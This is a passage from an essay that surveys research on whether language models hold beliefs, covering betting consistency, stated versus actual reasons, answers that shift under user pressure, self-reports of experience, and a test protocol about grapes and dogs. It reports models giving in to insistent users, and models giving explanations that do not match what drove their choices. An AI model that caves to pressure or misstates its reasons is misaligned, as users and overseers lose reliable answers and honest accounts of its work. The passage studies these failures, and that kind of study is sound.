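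The newest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, came out in early 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on models from 2026, so current models may fail at very different rates. Those two disagreed with their own examples only about 2 per cent of the time. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models at applying definitions overall, so we can't assume that a model that defines a concept well will also use it well.

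### Bets and reasons that don't match

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely future events were, using open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then told the models the market's probability for each event and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs.

The right side to bet on depends on the price as well as the probability. Suppose a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance, and a ticket that pays £1 if it happens costs 80p. By the model's own figure the ticket is worth only 70p. A ticket that pays £1 if the event doesn't happen costs 20p and is worth 30p, so the model should buy that one.

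In every condition, each model chose the side favoured by its stated probability in at most 79 per cent of cases, and the GPT models often chose the other side in a majority of cases. Each model mostly bet the same way when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from making the most money to a more cautious one, so something steady other than the stated probability was guiding the bets.

The models may have backed whichever outcome they thought more likely and ignored the price. In the example above, such a model would bet on the event. That would be a mistake about betting, and the 70 per cent could still be what the model believed. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet properly on a fair coin, but a fair coin wouldn't expose this mistake, because neither side is more likely. Alternatively, seeing the price may have changed the model's mind. But a model that moved partway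 from 70 towards 80 per cent would still have reason to bet against the event.

Smolin and Wilder found a much closer match between probabilities and decisions in the most capable models they tested, so the gap between them isn't a permanent feature of language models. Where the gap does appear, the problem is with the attitude, because the content of the model's figure of 70 per cent is clear. We can't treat that figure as the model's degree of belief if it plays no part in what the model does.

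The reasons that models give can also fail to match their choices. When Freedman and Toni compared the two, the options were drugs, policies or pieces of software, each low, medium or high on four attributes. From 400 problems, they estimated how much weight a model gave to each attribute, using the formula

$$\log\frac{P(\text{chooses }A)}{P(\text{chooses }B)}=\beta_0+\sum_f\beta_f d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the number of levels by which option *A* beats option *B* on attribute $f$. Suppose $\beta_0$ is zero and a model's choices imply weights of 1 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for durability. Drug *A* is two levels better on efficacy and one better on durability, while drug *B* is one level better on safety. The total is $2+0.4-0.8=1.6$, so the model should choose *A* about 83 per cent of the time, mainly for its efficacy. If it chooses *A* and says that durability mattered most, its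 stated reason doesn't match its habits.

The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, but the model named the same attribute as the formula only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches were between attributes of similar importance. The model and the formula disagreed 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the two leading attributes were closest in importance, and 11 per cent of the time in the quarter where one was clearly ahead.

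When the formula and the model disagreed about which attribute mattered most, the formula was usually the better guide. In 314 such cases, Freedman and Toni hid one attribute and let the model choose again. Hiding the attribute the formula had picked changed the choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the one the model had named. A model's statement that durability mattered most is therefore weak evidence that it did. The model may still have been sincere, since it could have held a false belief about its own reasons.

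### Answers that change in conversation

Some beliefs are so basic that we would expect a person to keep them whatever anyone said. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for such beliefs in models by challenging them on science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. They report in the abstract that most models failed to maintain a stable view, and that some recent ones were steadier on some key points but "still failed under pressure". In a supplement, however, they say that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted the manipulation in all five subjects. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the abstract refers to other recent models or a model can count as resisting overall despite some lapses. Either way, the older models' failures are poor evidence about the newer ones.

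A model that gives in when a user disagrees may have changed its belief or may only be going along with the user. We could find out which by asking a question that depends on the disputed claim without mentioning it. Suppose a user persuades a model to agree that water boils at the same temperature at any altitude. If the model later tells the same user to boil eggs for longer in the mountains, it probably agreed without changing its belief.

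Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded which answers the models kept. A model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that it always does, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when the researchers measured confidence by how often the model repeated an answer, and −0.89 when they used the probabilities it assigned to its next token. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to how firmly the model holds its answers.

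A change of answer can also come from bad reasoning rather than deference. In another test, Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements and asked how likely diabetes was. They then revealed the rest and asked again, without challenging the first answer. For most of the models, the second estimate predicted the real diagnosis less well than the first.

When a model reasons badly, it's difficult to tell whether its opinion has shifted or it has just made a mistake. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) address this with multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, such as asking for a prime number between 10 and 20 and offering 11, 13, 17 and 19. Since the model can't be wrong, we need only check whether it still favours the same option after the text has continued. Size alone did not make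 models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics helped, but it also led to more logical failures. A model can therefore keep an opinion while making more visible errors in its reasoning, and Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that belief consistency and superficial consistency don't always go together.

Sometimes a model may have no opinion for a conversation to change. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which a model has to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The target tends to shift during the game. Suppose the model says that it has thought of an animal, and that the animal has four legs and isn't a pet. These answers fit a cow, a lion and hundreds of other animals. A person who gave them would have one of these in mind, but nothing in the written conversation records the model's choice, and the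 model may not have made one. If it hasn't, its claim to have thought of an animal is false, even if every later answer is consistent with that claim.

If we claim only that a model gives a certain answer when a user first asks, that claim is still true if the model later backs down. In these cases, we go wrong by assuming, without checking, that the model will give the same answer throughout the conversation, or by mistaking a polite retreat for a change of mind.

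### Reports about experience, preferences and identity

Most chatbots say no when asked whether they have experiences. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that a prompt can reverse this answer. They told models to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding their output back in, without mentioning consciousness. Then they asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. They ran 50 trials per condition on each of seven models. Six models reported an experience in 66 to 100 per cent of trials after this prompt, but almost never did so after writing about the Roman Empire, after listing ideas about consciousness, or with no preparation.

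Claude 4 Opus was the exception. It reported an experience in every trial after the special prompt, but also in every trial without preparation and in 82 per cent of trials after the Roman history. When the preparation was about consciousness, the figure fell to 22 per cent. Berg and colleagues suspect that explicit talk of consciousness triggers a disclaimer learned in training.

In an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, turning down internal features associated with deception and role-play made the model more likely to say that it was conscious. This could mean that its usual denials are lies. It could instead mean that the change weakened a trained habit of speaking as a certain kind of assistant, in which case neither answer would be more sincere than the other.

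Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such statements to their origin. She used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published the training text and versions of the models from many stages of training. The usual formula for denying consciousness was almost absent from the text that the models first learned from. It was common in the sample conversations that people deliberately added later, though these made up only about one part in 6,700 of OLMo's training text. A later stage of training suppressed most of the remaining claims to be conscious.

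Šekrst argues that a machine's first-person statement is evidence for what it says only if the statement is about the machine and is caused in part by the state it reports. When a model that has only learned to continue text writes "I am tired", the "I" refers to whatever imaginary person would have written that passage. Even OLMo's finished assistant described an ordinary human day when asked for its diary. After training as an assistant, a model may use "I" for itself more reliably, but Šekrst found no sign that its reports depended on its states.

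This is why even a perfectly consistent set of reports may reflect only training. Let $E$ be the claim that a model has experiences, and $R$ its statement that it has none. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(\text{not }E\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(R\mid\text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}.$$

If training makes a model deny having experiences 99 per cent of the time whether or not it has any, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a denial doesn't change the odds that the model has experiences. A hundred more denials in different wordings wouldn't change the odds either, nor would a hundred affirmations from a model trained to affirm.

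Models learn from training to name Canberra as the capital of Australia, just as they learn to deny having experiences. But people wrote that Canberra is the capital because it is, so the fact helped to cause the model's answer, whereas the people who wrote the sample denials could not check the model's states. Training may still have given the model a belief that it lacks experiences, as schooling gives people beliefs. We might reasonably say that it had if the denial fitted with the model's related answers and guided its choices. We would then know something about the model's opinions but nothing about its experiences, and since a short prompt can reverse the denial, the model would hold even that opinion only in a limited range of contexts.

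Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the chatbots people use, so her findings may not apply to those chatbots. Her second condition could also be met. Berg and colleagues cite work by Lindsey in which researchers altered a model's internal activity and the model detected and reported the change. A report that changes with the state it describes is evidence about that state, though not about whether the state feels like anything.

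Reports of preferences can also mislead simply because the model was forced to choose. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues that made models choose between saving the lives of people from different countries. A model that favours one country in most trials appears to value its citizens more. But when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Someone who doesn't care which country they name will still name one if they have to, perhaps because of a trivial association, so the original answers may not have expressed a preference.

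Graham and colleagues tried to exclude such cases, along with ambiguous questions, from a test of their own. They asked each model 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into positions that nobody could sincerely hold together. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in position $k$, the effective number of positions is

$$e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

An even split between two positions scores 2, and a 19–1 split scores 1.22. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on narrow, often harmful material were less consistent. When asked who it was, the ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times, while a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of itself.

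Another of these models had been trained on harmless-looking answers that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Earlier researchers had asked for its name, its parents' names, its birthplace and its doctor, and concluded that it had adopted Hitler's persona. But Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked, "Who am I?" A model that had adopted the persona should distinguish itself from the user. The earlier questions were all about the model, so they could not distinguish a belief that it was Hitler from a tendency to bring up Hitler whoever the question was about.

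### Whether people do the same

People fail many of these tests too. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports that models break the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. Xu and colleagues modelled their tests on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers to agree with a group. One dissenter greatly reduced the pressure on Asch's subjects, and one speaker who gave the right answer likewise improved the models' accuracy. Neuroscience News describes an experiment in which GPT-4o's view of Vladimir Putin shifted after it wrote an essay about him. As with people, the shift was larger when the essay seemed to be its own choice.

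Giving way to pressure or adding up probabilities badly on one occasion doesn't prove that a model has no beliefs. Many of the subjects who went along with the group in Asch's conformity experiments still believed what they saw, and a gambler who misjudges the odds still has opinions about the horses. If we don't conclude from these failures that people lack beliefs, we need some further reason to conclude it about models.

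The reply is less convincing as a reason to trust a single answer from a model as much as a person's. We have spent our lives learning which mistakes tend to go together in people. A student who can define slant rhyme can nearly always recognise one, so we can infer a good deal from her definition about what else she can do. The potemkin study gives some reason to doubt that this holds for models. Similar behaviour may also have different causes in people and models. A model could shift its view after writing an essay because texts that begin by praising someone usually go on praising him, and not because it felt a need to justify itself.

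The comparison between people and language models fails almost completely for reports about experience. A child learns to say "It hurts" when she falls over and adults can see that she is hurt. They correct her if she uses the words at the wrong times, so her reports come to depend on her pain. Nobody has taught a language model to report its states in this way, because nobody can yet see when it is in those states.

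### Testing whether a model believes that grapes are poisonous to dogs

Suppose a model says that grapes are poisonous to dogs, and we want to know whether it believes this. We first choose a range of cases, such as questions about feeding pet dogs, in English, each in a new conversation. Then we ask "Are grapes poisonous to dogs?" 20 times. If the model says yes every time, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of answering no is below about 14 per cent, since $1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.14$.

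Next we rephrase the question so that the right answer is no, as in "Are grapes a safe treat for a dog?" This exposes a model that tends to agree with anything. We could also ask which item on a list a dog should not eat.

The neighbour questions test what the model means when it answers that grapes are dangerous to dogs. Seedless grapes and raisins are also dangerous to dogs, and a dog can seem well for hours before it becomes ill. If the model's answers reflect these facts, its belief is evidently about the right sort of danger. Asking whether grapes grow on vines tells us nothing about what the model believes they do to dogs.

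To test the model's choices, we ask it for a dog biscuit recipe that uses three of five ingredients (oats, carrots, pumpkin, eggs and grapes), without mentioning poison. A model that chose at random would leave out grapes 40 per cent of the time, so it would leave them out in all of five separate conversations only about 1 per cent of the time ($0.4^5\approx0.01$). The model we're testing might avoid grapes because they make biscuits soggy, so we also ask it for biscuits for children. If grapes often appear in the children's recipes and never in the dogs', sogginess isn't the explanation.

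Finally, we test how the model responds under pressure. In some conversations, we first mention that blueberries are fine for dogs, which is true but irrelevant. In others, a user insists that grapes are harmless, and we then ask for the recipe. We might also have the model play a vet or a careless dog owner to see whether the belief changes with the role.

| What the model does | What we could justifiably say |
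|---|---|
| Gives the expected answers and leaves grapes out of the dog biscuits, even under pressure | Within this range, it believes that grapes are poisonous to dogs |
| Always says that seedless grapes and raisins are safe | It believes something narrower, perhaps that grape seeds harm dogs |
| Answers the questions about seedless grapes and raisins unpredictably | It reliably affirms the sentence, but its answers don't settle what danger it has in mind |
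| Answers correctly in some wordings and not in others | It believes this, at most, in the conditions that those wordings create |
| Answers every question correctly but puts grapes in the dog biscuits | It has the information for answering questions but doesn't use it in recipes |
| Agrees with the insistent user but still leaves the grapes out | It is going along with the user and hasn't changed its mind |
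| Agrees with the insistent user and adds grapes | In that conversation, it no longer believes that grapes are poisonous to dogs |
| Gives the expected answers only when it plays a vet | At most, the vet persona believes it |

Real results will often fall between these rows. A model might add grapes in two recipes out of ten, or get raisins right but seedless grapes wrong half the time. We could then report the figures for each condition, much as an access table does, instead of a yes or a no.

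Suppose a model correctly says that grapes are poisonous to dogs but includes them in a recipe for dog biscuits. We can show it the recipe and ask whether a dog could safely eat the biscuits. If it immediately points out the grapes and withdraws the recipe, it was like Smith with his match, who knew that flames ignite gasoline but didn't think of it in time. If it defends the recipe because a few grapes won't hurt a large dog, its belief had a different content than its first answer suggested. By "poisonous" it meant something like "harmful in large amounts", which is consistent with the recipe.
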